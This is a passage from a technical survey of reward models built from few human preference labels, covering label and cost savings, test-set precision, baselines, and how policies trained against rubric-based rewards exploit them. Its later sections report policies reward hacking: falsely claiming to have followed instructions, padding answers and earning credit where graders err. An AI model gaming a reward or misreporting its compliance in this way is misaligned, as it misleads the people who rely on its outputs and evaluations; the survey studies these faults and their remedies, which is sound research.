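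Compared with the two-pass model, the saving depends on the target score. To reach 73.2%, the ordinary model needs about 18% of the pairs and the method needs 10%, a 1.8-fold saving. To reach 74.2%, the ordinary model needs 50% and the method about 18%, a 2.8-fold saving. The ordinary model's best score was 74.5%, with 80% of the data, and the method matched that with 20%, a fourfold saving. The last figure is uncertain because the ordinary model's curve is almost flat from 50% of the data onwards and each point has a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

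The main claim is that on RewardBench 2 the method matched the ordinary model's full-data score with about 30% fewer pairs, a saving factor of about 1.5. When both were trained on 10% of the pairs, the method scored three points lower than the ordinary model, and at 20% they were level. The saving therefore grew as the target score rose. In the theory of feature models, by contrast, the saving shrinks as the target approaches the approximation floor. The agreement signal has no such floor because the model still sees all of the text.

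The saving disappears when individual human judgements are counted instead of pairs, because measuring agreement took four annotators per pair. To reach 74.2% on the human test, the method used about 18% of the pairs, but with four judgements on each, it needed 1.4 times as many judgements as the ordinary model. On RewardBench 2 it used 2.7 times as many. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues treat agreement as a proof of concept and hope to find cheaper signals. Using the cheapest one they tried, how long the annotator took, lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 47.2.

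As a control, they also replaced the agreement scores with random ones and trained again. On the human test, this version scored 72.2%, 1.3 points above the three-pass model, even though the random scores contained no information about people's preferences, apparently because the new loss reduced overfitting. On RewardBench 2, the random version scored about five points below the ordinary model, so the gain there did come from agreement. A shop could run the same control by giving each summary the feature scores of a randomly chosen summary, and any advantage that remained would not be due to the features.

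### From labels to money

A label saving counts only the training comparisons. Suppose a feature model needs 940 comparisons to reach a certain accuracy and an ordinary model needs 5,000 to reach the same accuracy. Suppose also that each comparison costs $5 and that experts spend 60 hours, at $100 an hour, choosing and defining the features.

| | Ordinary model | Feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | $25,000 | $4,700 |
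| Expert time | none | $6,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $10,700 |

Dividing the first total by the second gives a cost saving of only 2.3, compared with a label saving of 5.3. If the experts needed 203 hours instead of 60, the two models would cost the same.

The price of a comparison matters just as much. At $1 each, the ordinary model costs $5,000 and the feature model $6,940, so the shop would lose money by saving labels. At $10 each, the ordinary model costs 3.2 times as much as the feature model. That ratio can't exceed 5.3 at any label price, because the feature model still needs 940 comparisons to the ordinary model's 5,000.

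Reusing the features spreads the expert time over several projects. If shoppers' tastes change and the shop has to collect new comparisons, the ordinary model will have cost $50,000 after two rounds, 3.2 times the feature model's $15,400. But if the shop replaces its grader and has to label 500 summaries at $2 each to check the new one, the feature model's total rises by $1,000. A fair report lists these items separately so that readers with other prices can recalculate the totals.

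### How precisely a test set can measure a saving

Test labels limit what a team can claim. Suppose a reward model picks the preferred output in 70% of 940 held-out comparisons. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 940), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Narrowing it takes many more labels:

| Test comparisons | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
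| 100 | ± 9.0 points |
| 500 | ± 4.0 |
| 940 | ± 2.9 |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 |
| 8,000 | ± 1.0 |

A project that needs only 940 comparisons for training may need several times as many for testing. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reduce the number needed for testing, because it averages out randomness in training but not in the choice of test pairs.

Testing two models on the same pairs makes the difference in their accuracy easier to measure, because only the pairs on which they choose different winners affect it. If two models of similar accuracy disagree on 20% of 940 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 percentage points. If they disagree on only 10%, it falls to 2.0. Testing each model on a separate set of 940 pairs would give a margin of 4.1 points.

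A margin of three points can make the estimated saving very uncertain. Suppose the baseline gains two points each time the number of comparisons doubles. (The two-pass model in the MultiPref experiment gained 1.7 points between 10% and 20% of the data.) Three points then corresponds to one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8 in either direction, so a measured 5.3-fold saving in labels could be anywhere from 1.9-fold to 15-fold.

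Disagreement among annotators makes this worse by pushing the curves closer together. If annotators are right only 72% of the time, as the 60% agreement on Reddit summaries suggests, a perfect reward model would score only 72% on single labels, and every real model would score between 50% and 72%. The majority choice of three such annotators is right about 81% of the time, which leaves more room between the curves. With 900 test labels, the shop has to choose between labeling 900 pairs once and having three annotators label each of 300 pairs. For rough tasks such as judging coverage, single labels on more pairs will usually be enough, but where annotators often disagree, it is worth trying both on a pilot set.

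A shop with only 940 comparisons can use cross-validation. It divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each model trains on 752 comparisons, while the test results cover all 940. To draw a learning curve, the shop repeats the process using smaller portions of the training data. The confidence interval is still about plus or minus three points, so this method can detect a large saving in labels but not a small one.

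### Starting from a general reward model

The baseline also has to be the best model a team could get without the domain knowledge. Few teams today would train a reward model from scratch, since they can download one already trained on general comparisons and fine-tune it on a few of their own.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in four roles, one for each domain, such as an academic researcher and a talk-show host. For each domain, they counted the reply in its own style as the preferred one, which gave 52,000 comparisons in total. A reward model built directly on the language model LLaMA-7B averaged 77.9% accuracy on held-out pairs from the four domains. Training it first on about 91,000 general human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness raised the average to 83.1%.

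Adding two further general datasets to the first stage lowered the average to 82.2%, so more general data isn't always better. Fine-tuning on a domain also reduced the model's accuracy on general comparisons. The researchers largely prevented this by also training the model to imitate the preferred replies, which lowered its accuracy in the domains by only 0.2 points. However, they never varied the number of domain comparisons, all of which came from ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't measure how many human labels were saved. The preferences were also artificial, because a model could do well just by recognising a style.

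*GRAM* (2025) comes closer to current practice. It fine-tunes a general reward model on 1,000 to 3,000 comparisons from one task and plots curves for ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. The general model did better throughout. With 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it scored 75.6%, about as well as a model trained on all 92,000.

Dividing 92,000 by 3,000 gives a factor of 31, which is only an upper limit on the saving at this accuracy. If the baseline had already levelled off at 30,000 comparisons, the saving would be a factor of ten. The factor of 31 also leaves out any human work that went into the general model, but that work differs from a shop's own expert hours because one team does it and every later team can use the result.

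Other recent methods make this competing approach stronger. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a first stage that needs no preference labels, in which the model learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart. A short second stage on human rankings teaches it which differences people care about. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights existing comparisons from mixed sources so that the reward model suits one target dataset. A shop might find that some public comparisons of summaries are nearly as useful as its own.

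Expert-chosen features can still outperform these alternatives, especially if the task depends on criteria that general data rarely covers. But the shop should fine-tune a public reward model on its 940 comparisons before it credits the features with any benefit.

### Two medical examples

Medicine is a harder test, because labels from doctors are expensive and general reward models may lack medical knowledge. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, built 3,500 pairs of accepted and rejected answers from iCliniq, a medical consultation site, and kept 500 for testing. Their method gets several training examples from each labelled pair by having a language model judge it several times, with written reasoning. A judgement is good if it picks the accepted answer and bad otherwise. The method pairs each good judgement with each bad one, so two good and three bad judgements yield six training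 examples, from which the model learns to prefer the good ones. Examples in which the model sounded confident get more weight.

| Model | Medical training pairs | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, asked directly | 0 | 51% |
| Ordinary reward model on the same Llama | 3,000 | 68% |
| GFRIEND on the same Llama | 3,000 | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, asked directly | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0 | 81% |

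The 15-point lead over the ordinary reward model is far too large for a test of 500 pairs to produce by chance. It shows a better use of the same 3,000 comparisons, but for only one amount of medical data, so it can't be turned into a label saving. (Zhao and colleagues do draw learning curves, but for general conversation.)

The ordinary model may also have been a weak baseline. Trained on 3,000 general comparisons, it picked the better answer in only 46.7% of pairs on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing. A general training stage might have closed part of the gap in medicine too.

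GPT-4o scored within two points of GFRIEND without any training on these pairs, and a test of this size can't reliably show which is better. A clinic that could send its data to an outside model would have had little need for the 3,000 comparisons. The result is more useful to a clinic with strict privacy rules, which might value a small model it can run itself.

*MedGUIDE* (2025) uses expert scores instead of comparisons. Six medical experts rated 500 multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, and a reward model trained on those ratings then scored another 15,500 questions. The model scored 31 questions for every one the experts rated, but this ratio doesn't show how many labels were saved either, because a simpler model might have needed more or fewer than 500 rated questions.

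### Having AI label everything and people correct it

The other strong rival keeps the full-size dataset and gives people only the doubtful pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the annotation effort. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, guided by a short description of the task and a list of criteria.
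2. An ordinary reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. A program sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. It trusts the labels at the top of the list, reverses those at the very bottom, and sends pairs just above the bottom to people.
4. The next reward model learns from the trusted labels and the human ones. Each human label appears four times, and the program leaves out many of the pairs in the middle.

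Suppose GPT-4o prefers a headphone summary that lists every feature, but the reward model scores that summary 0.3 lower than the alternative. The reward model has trained on thousands of GPT-4o's labels and still can't fit this one. Either GPT-4o made a mistake or the pair is hard to judge, and in both cases it is worth paying a person to judge it.

The experiments used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training comparisons, and the Reddit summaries, with 93,000. The researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset:

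| Dataset | GPT-4o's labels alone | After human corrections | Human labels, as a share of the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6%, about 9,700 |
| Reddit summaries | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7%, about 6,500 |

Most of the gain came from carefully choosing which pairs humans labeled. The same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on the summaries. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds, but reached only 75.8% without the repeated human labels and the filtering.

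Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used revised human labels as the truth in every experiment, which explains why their accuracies look too high. According to their appendix, they first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. Human annotators agree with each other on only 60% to 69% of Reddit summary pairs in Banerjee and colleagues' study and in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, so no model should match raw human choices 88% of the time.

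The labels were revised because both datasets contain many mistakes, and the method would otherwise have sent annotators to exactly the pairs with wrong labels. Policies trained on the revised labels also outperformed those trained on the originals. But the revised labels come partly from a reward model, and another reward model can learn such labels more easily than human ones. If the test labels changed in the same proportions, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the corrected models would agree with the original human choices about 70% of the time on HH-RLHF and 73% on the summaries.

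No new annotators took part. When the method required a human label, the program looked up the revised label, so every correction was right by definition. People make more mistakes when they label hard pairs, and the method repeats each of those mistakes four times.

The 6% and 7% would correspond to using about 17 and 14 times fewer labels if ordinary training needed the full set to reach the same accuracy. The study doesn't establish this, because its only baselines are GPT-4o's labels, those labels with random corrections, and the full human set. It has no ordinary reward model trained on, say, 10,000 or 40,000 human labels alone. The researchers also chose a quarter of the data, and the 6% and 7%, after looking at test accuracy.

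The results for trained policies are some support for the method. A language model judge compared each policy's outputs with those of a policy that had only learned by imitation:

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o with targeted corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
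| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, revised | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The lead over the revised human labels, just over two points, is barely larger than chance could explain with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset. The lead over GPT-4o alone on HH-RLHF is much clearer. Targeted correction probably saves many labels, but the published figure measures how few human labels are needed to recover labels that a reward model has already cleaned using the full set.

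This competing method also uses domain knowledge, since its prompt for GPT-4o lists the properties of a good summary in order of importance. A team could test the effect of that knowledge by running the method twice with the same number of human labels, once with its experts' criteria in the prompt and once with only "pick the better summary". It would then compare the two reward models on held-out human choices.

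### What the main studies compared

The table lists the baseline behind each study's main claim and whether both sides learned from the same comparisons.

| Study | Comparisons used | Other human input | Baseline | Same comparisons? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | 940 from experts | Discussions to choose features | Size of a public dataset, about 20,000 | No | Quality of summaries |
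| Go and colleagues | 20,000 per dataset | Researchers wrote the features | Ordinary reward model | Yes, one size | Win rate, judged by Claude 2 |
| Mu and colleagues | None on safety | 518 labelled completions, a written policy | Human safety ratings | No | F1 of the policy |
| Xie and colleagues | 70 | None | Reward model trained on 26 million pairs | No | Preference accuracy |
| Liu, Yan and colleagues | 3,000, from people and AI | None | Other groups' reward models | No | Preference accuracy |
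| Hauptvogel and colleagues | About 900 to 14,500, from people or GPT-4 | Study of a tenth of each dataset | Ordinary reward model | Yes, several sizes | F1, close to preference accuracy |
| Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues | About 580 to 5,800 | Three more labels per pair | Ordinary reward model | Yes, ten sizes | Preference accuracy |
| Cheng and colleagues | 52,000 from ChatGPT | About 91,000 general comparisons | The same model without general training | Yes, one size | Preference accuracy |
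| *GRAM* | 1,000 to 3,000 | A general reward model | Ordinary reward models | Yes, several sizes | Preference accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 medical pairs | None | Ordinary reward model | Yes, one size | Preference accuracy |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | About 9,700 and 6,500 | All original labels, to revise the truth | The full set of revised labels | No, a small share against all | Accuracy on revised labels |

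The claimed savings are smaller in fairer comparisons. Xie and colleagues' factor of 370,000 and Nath and colleagues' factor of 21 both come from rows with no matched baseline. Researchers tested Hauptvogel and colleagues' heuristics and the agreement signal in MultiPref at several sizes, and where these methods saved any labels, they did so by a factor of between one and four. The studies used different methods, which may explain some of the difference in savings. But none of the studies in the table that trained both the method and its baseline at several sizes tested expert-chosen features or written rules.

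Go and colleagues needed only one more measurement to show how many labels were saved. Their consistency test used feature models and ordinary reward models trained on 100 to 10,000 comparisons. Scoring those models on held-out human choices would produce a learning curve for each type, and the public datasets already contain the labels this requires.

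## Checking the reward once a policy is trained against it

A reward model trained on few labels is useful only if its scores stay reliable while a policy trains against them. Held-out comparisons can't show whether they do, because they contain only outputs collected beforehand. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of output that the comparisons don't contain.

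Suppose one in 200 of the shop's review summaries has a flaw that the grader misses, and that such a summary scores higher than any summary without the flaw. Only about 1% of random pairs include a flawed summary, so the flaw lowers preference accuracy by at most about one point, too little to detect with a test set of 940 pairs. But if the policy writes 256 summaries of the same reviews and the shop keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 72% chance that it keeps a flawed one. Reinforcement learning can train the policy to write flawed summaries every time.

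### Best-of-n selection as a cheap test

Keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs is best-of-n selection. It leaves the policy unchanged, so it needs no training run, and a larger n puts more pressure on the reward model. A standard formula for how far the selected outputs move from the policy's usual ones (their Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256.

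The test also needs a second measure of quality that isn't used in the selection, such as human judgement, a stronger model or a program. A developer plots the reward model's score and the second measure as n grows. If the score keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls, the selection is overoptimising the reward model.

Go and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on their 14-feature reward models for conversation. A small language model, Flan-T5-Large, wrote 256 replies to each of 100 held-out prompts. The first experiment was the consistency test described earlier, with 10,000 comparisons for each model in a pair. The researchers selected replies with the first model and scored them with the second. For standard reward models the two scores moved apart as n grew, so the first model's favourites owed part of their score to accidents in its own training sample. The two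 feature models stayed much closer together, up to n = 256 with Flan-T5-XL as the grader. (With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the researchers stopped at n = 16 to save computing.)

The second experiment copied a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who had studied overoptimisation of learned reward models in 2023. A "gold" reward model, trained on a larger dataset, stands in for people. It labels the training comparisons, the models under test learn from those labels, and each then selects replies. Go and colleagues averaged both scores at each n and calculated the rank correlation between them:

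| Reward model that selected the replies | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 as grader | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 features, Flan-T5-XL as grader | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

A correlation of 1 means that the gold score rose whenever the reward model's score did. On SHP, a rise in the standard model's score was almost useless for predicting the gold score. The feature models' scores also drifted away from the gold score, but later and by less. The first row overstates how well GPT-3.5 does, because overoptimisation has had little chance to appear by n = 16. The gold model is only another reward model, so neither column can reflect a property that it doesn't measure.

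### What few weights protect against

Go and colleagues say their feature models agree because the models have few weights. A standard model with 3 billion parameters can learn to reward a phrase that happened to appear in several preferred replies, and selecting replies by reward then favors those that contain it. A feature model can't reward a phrase unless the phrase changes the grader's scores.

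The same restriction means the reward model doesn't penalize rudeness, because it has no feature for tone. A policy can even earn more reward by becoming rude if blunt sentences leave room for one more product aspect. The first experiment can't detect this, because two models with the same feature list both ignore tone, however different their training comparisons were.

Best-of-n at least shows which features the selection increases. When Go and colleagues plotted individual features against n, readability rose less than detail and attention to context. A team that sees detail rising fast and readability hardly changing has reason to have people read the selected summaries before starting a training run.

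### A more accurate reward can train a worse policy

ReVeR, a recent rubric-based system, provides a direct comparison between preference accuracy and what happens in training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained two 4-billion-parameter models for it. The first writes a rubric from the user's instruction alone, without seeing any answers. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which an answer meets or fails, or a principle, which gets a score from 0 to 100. The second model grades one answer at a time and can run a short program to check anything countable, such as a word limit. The reward is

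reward = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101.

An answer that meets three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles scores 3.10. The principles always add less than 1, so they affect the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the rubrics and gradings that both models learned to imitate. Liu and Wang used preference labels only to filter these examples, keeping the 30,310 of 41,388 pairs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores agreed with the label. They then trained the rubric writer further by reinforcement learning on about 7,100 comparisons. A rubric received a reward of 1 if it led the grader to score the preferred answer strictly higher, and 0 otherwise.

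The extra training raised average preference accuracy across eleven tests from 68.1% to 69.1%. It also made the rubrics less like those experts wrote for the same instructions. The match, measured by F1, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on prompts with precise instructions.

Ties explain much of the change. Two answers often meet the same hard rules, and a rubric that scored both equally received no reward, so the writer moved towards principles, which almost always separate two answers. On the precise instructions, the share of hard rules dropped from 66% to 53%. General criteria about accuracy or practicality replaced ones such as "written entirely in Spanish". Some of the fall in F1 may only reflect differences in wording. For the prompt "how to drink water", the later rubric required an answer clear enough to follow without special knowledge, and the automatic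 matcher did not match this to the experts' "clear step-by-step structure".

Liu and Wang next used four rewards to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two ways. With DPO, the policy learns from its own best and worst answers out of eight. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, it keeps writing new answers and the reward scores each one. The two rival systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare answers in pairs and have no programs to run. The policy scores are averages over tests of instruction following and general chat:

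| Reward | Preference accuracy | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, before the extra training | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after the extra training | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but the policy trained against it with GRPO scored below its starting point. The policy had learned to praise its own answers. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, 56 of its 541 answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one from the starting policy. On another test, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4% before training. Its win rate with chat judges on Arena-Hard still rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after a correction for style.

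The less faithful rubrics did no clear harm. ReVeR's extra training lowered the DPO score by half a point and raised the GRPO score by 0.8, but Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so neither difference is strong evidence. The evidence against relying on preference accuracy comes from the Rubric-ARM policy, which was also trained only once but showed a much larger effect.

It also shows that best-of-n can miss an exploit that is rare in the starting policy. That policy claimed compliance about once in 541 answers. At that rate, 16 samples would include such a claim only 3% of the time, and 256 samples would include one 38% of the time. Best-of-16 would probably have missed this fault in Rubric-ARM. A bad best-of-n result is a good reason to fix the reward, but checks during training are still needed even if the test finds nothing.

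### How policies exploit rubrics

Exploitation can come from a grader that misapplies a criterion or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models re-graded the answers. Of the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, the researchers counted those that all three models rejected.

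With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak grader had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, a rate many teams would accept, but the policy learned to earn credit where the grader was wrong. A check of the grader on old outputs therefore goes out of date as the policy changes.

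Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. A team can prevent some of the partial-answer mistakes by splitting criteria such as "names the drug and its dose" in two.

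Using a stronger grader did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with that grader to the untrained policy on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore reliably raise its score by adding material, and longer answers contained more false claims.

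This is an approximation floor, and training the policy against the reward has turned it into a loss of quality. The evidence is limited because all the judgements came from models and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help. The panel of models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check doesn't cover the overall judgements.

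In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a gold grader on a separate test. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit.

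In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly added claims that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers received full credit for 41% of prompts, so the rubric provided no training signal on those prompts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) take a more controlled approach, building known biases into a grader so that they can see when a policy begins to exploit them.

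### Remedies and how much they help

Yang and colleagues tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt still face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer pays every time. These are the gold scores with no dropout and with about half of the criteria dropped:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
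|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the late average with dropout is ten points below the best score without it, so a team that had stopped near the peak would have done better. Stopping at the right time requires a gold grader, which cost about 20 times as much per word as the training grader, but a team only has to run it on a small test set every 20 steps or so. The gold grader in this study also applied the rubric, so a team relying on it may stop too late if the rubric leaves something out.

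Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that takes fewer resources. They have the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less likely those answers are without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. When the weak grader was used for training, its score kept rising until the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The gap can't be used to detect a missing criterion either.

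When a policy can exploit the reward by persuading the grader, checking evidence works better than having the grader only read the answer. In one test, an instruction required at least 15 uses of the letter p. ReVeR's grader ran a program that counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and it picked the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had the same rule but picked the wrong answer every time. Policies trained with ReVeR claimed compliance at most twice in 541 answers. When no program can check a criterion, *OPD Before RL* makes the grader quote the lines that support its verdict and then checks the quotation.

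Other proposals change the rubric or how its verdicts are combined. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces the usual weighted sum of verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers currently differ most, but its medical score late in training was 27.0, compared with 28.2 without the method. They suspect that it gave extra weight to the criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

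### Four faults and their signs

A team that finds people disagreeing with its reward still has to work out which part failed. The four common faults leave different signs:

| Fault | Sign | Follow-up check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Errors cluster on one kind of prompt | Errors remain after people correct the grader's scores | Add the feature and refit |
| Wrong rule | Its fitted weight has the unexpected sign | The sign stays the same without overlapping features | Rewrite or remove the rule |
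| Grader error | The grader disagrees with a small hand-labelled set | Errors disappear after people correct the scores | Reword the prompt, use a program or change the grader |
| Double counting | Weights on correlated features change between refits | Their combined weight stays steady | Merge the features |

If the reward prefers the wrong summary of a blender's reviews, the grader may have missed an invented claim, or the features may not cover what the annotator disliked. To tell these faults apart, an expert scores both summaries by hand on the existing features and runs those scores through the same weights. If the ranking is now right, the grader's scores were wrong. The hand-labelled set should come from the trained policy's highest-scoring outputs, where exploits concentrate. With 100 outputs and 90% agreement on a feature, the margin of error is about six points, which is precise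 enough to catch a badly broken feature.

An unexpected sign can reveal a wrong rule only if the weight was fitted to human comparisons. Suppose the shop has a rule that rewards summaries under 60 words, and its fitted weight is negative. Customers may want longer summaries, or the rule may overlap with conciseness, whose weight already accounts for the preference for short summaries. The shop can refit without conciseness, and if the rule's weight is still negative, the rule is probably wrong. In OpenAI's system, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings that the rules had produced, so a mistaken rule would still have received the expected sign.

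The team can detect double counting by refitting the weights on random resamples of its comparisons. If aspect coverage gets 0.40 in one fit and 0.05 in the next, while opinion coverage goes from 0.05 to 0.40, the data supports a combined weight of about 0.45 but doesn't show how to split it between the two. Duplicates also weaken dropout, because when two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, which further improved the gold score in both subjects.

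### Checking for a missing feature

Suppose the shop has trained a policy against its seven-feature reward. It collects 400 fresh comparisons, 100 for each of four product types. Each pair contains a summary from the trained policy and one from the policy before reinforcement learning. (The numbers are invented.)

| Product type | Pairs | People agree with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 100 | 78 |
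| Clothing | 100 | 76 |
| Kitchen | 100 | 77 |
| Toys | 100 | 58 |
| All | 400 | 289 (72%) |

Agreement looks healthy overall, at 72%, but on toys it is 19 points lower than on the other three types combined. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of three and a half standard errors, even allowing for the shop's choice of the worst of four groups.

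The shop then reads the 42 toy pairs on which people disagreed with the reward. In 27 of them, the older summary mentions a safety complaint, such as a small part coming loose, and the new one omits it. This happens in only 5 of the 58 pairs on which people agreed with the reward. Few reviewers make such complaints, so omitting them hardly lowers the coverage scores, and the policy has used the space for aspects that raise the reward more. When an expert rescores the 27 pairs by hand on the seven features, the wrong summary still scores higher in most of them, so grader error can't be the main cause.

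The shop adds an eighth feature, which records whether a summary reports any safety complaint in the reviews. It refits the weights with the 400 comparisons included, because the original 940 may contain too few pairs that differ on this feature to set its weight. The shop got the idea for the feature from the toy pairs, so it can't also use them to test it. It retrains the policy and collects another 100 toy comparisons on the new summaries.

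A team should reserve money for about 500 fresh comparisons before training begins, because it can't collect them until the trained policy exists. With 100 pairs per group, the check finds a 17-point gap about four times in five. Finding a 10-point gap that often would take about 280 pairs per group, or 1,120 in all. At $5 each, 500 comparisons cost $2,500. An ordinary reward model needs fresh human checks too, so the totals in the earlier costing rise to $27,500 for the ordinary model and $13,200 for the one that uses domain knowledge. This reduces the cost saving from a factor of 2.3 to 2.1.

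Grouping by product finds only faults that affect some products more than others. If the trained policy has become rude across all products, agreement falls by a similar amount in every row. The shop should also count how often people prefer the new summaries to the old ones. If that share is near or below half while the reward's score has risen, the training has failed. The quickest way to find out why is to read annotators' written reasons for a few dozen choices.
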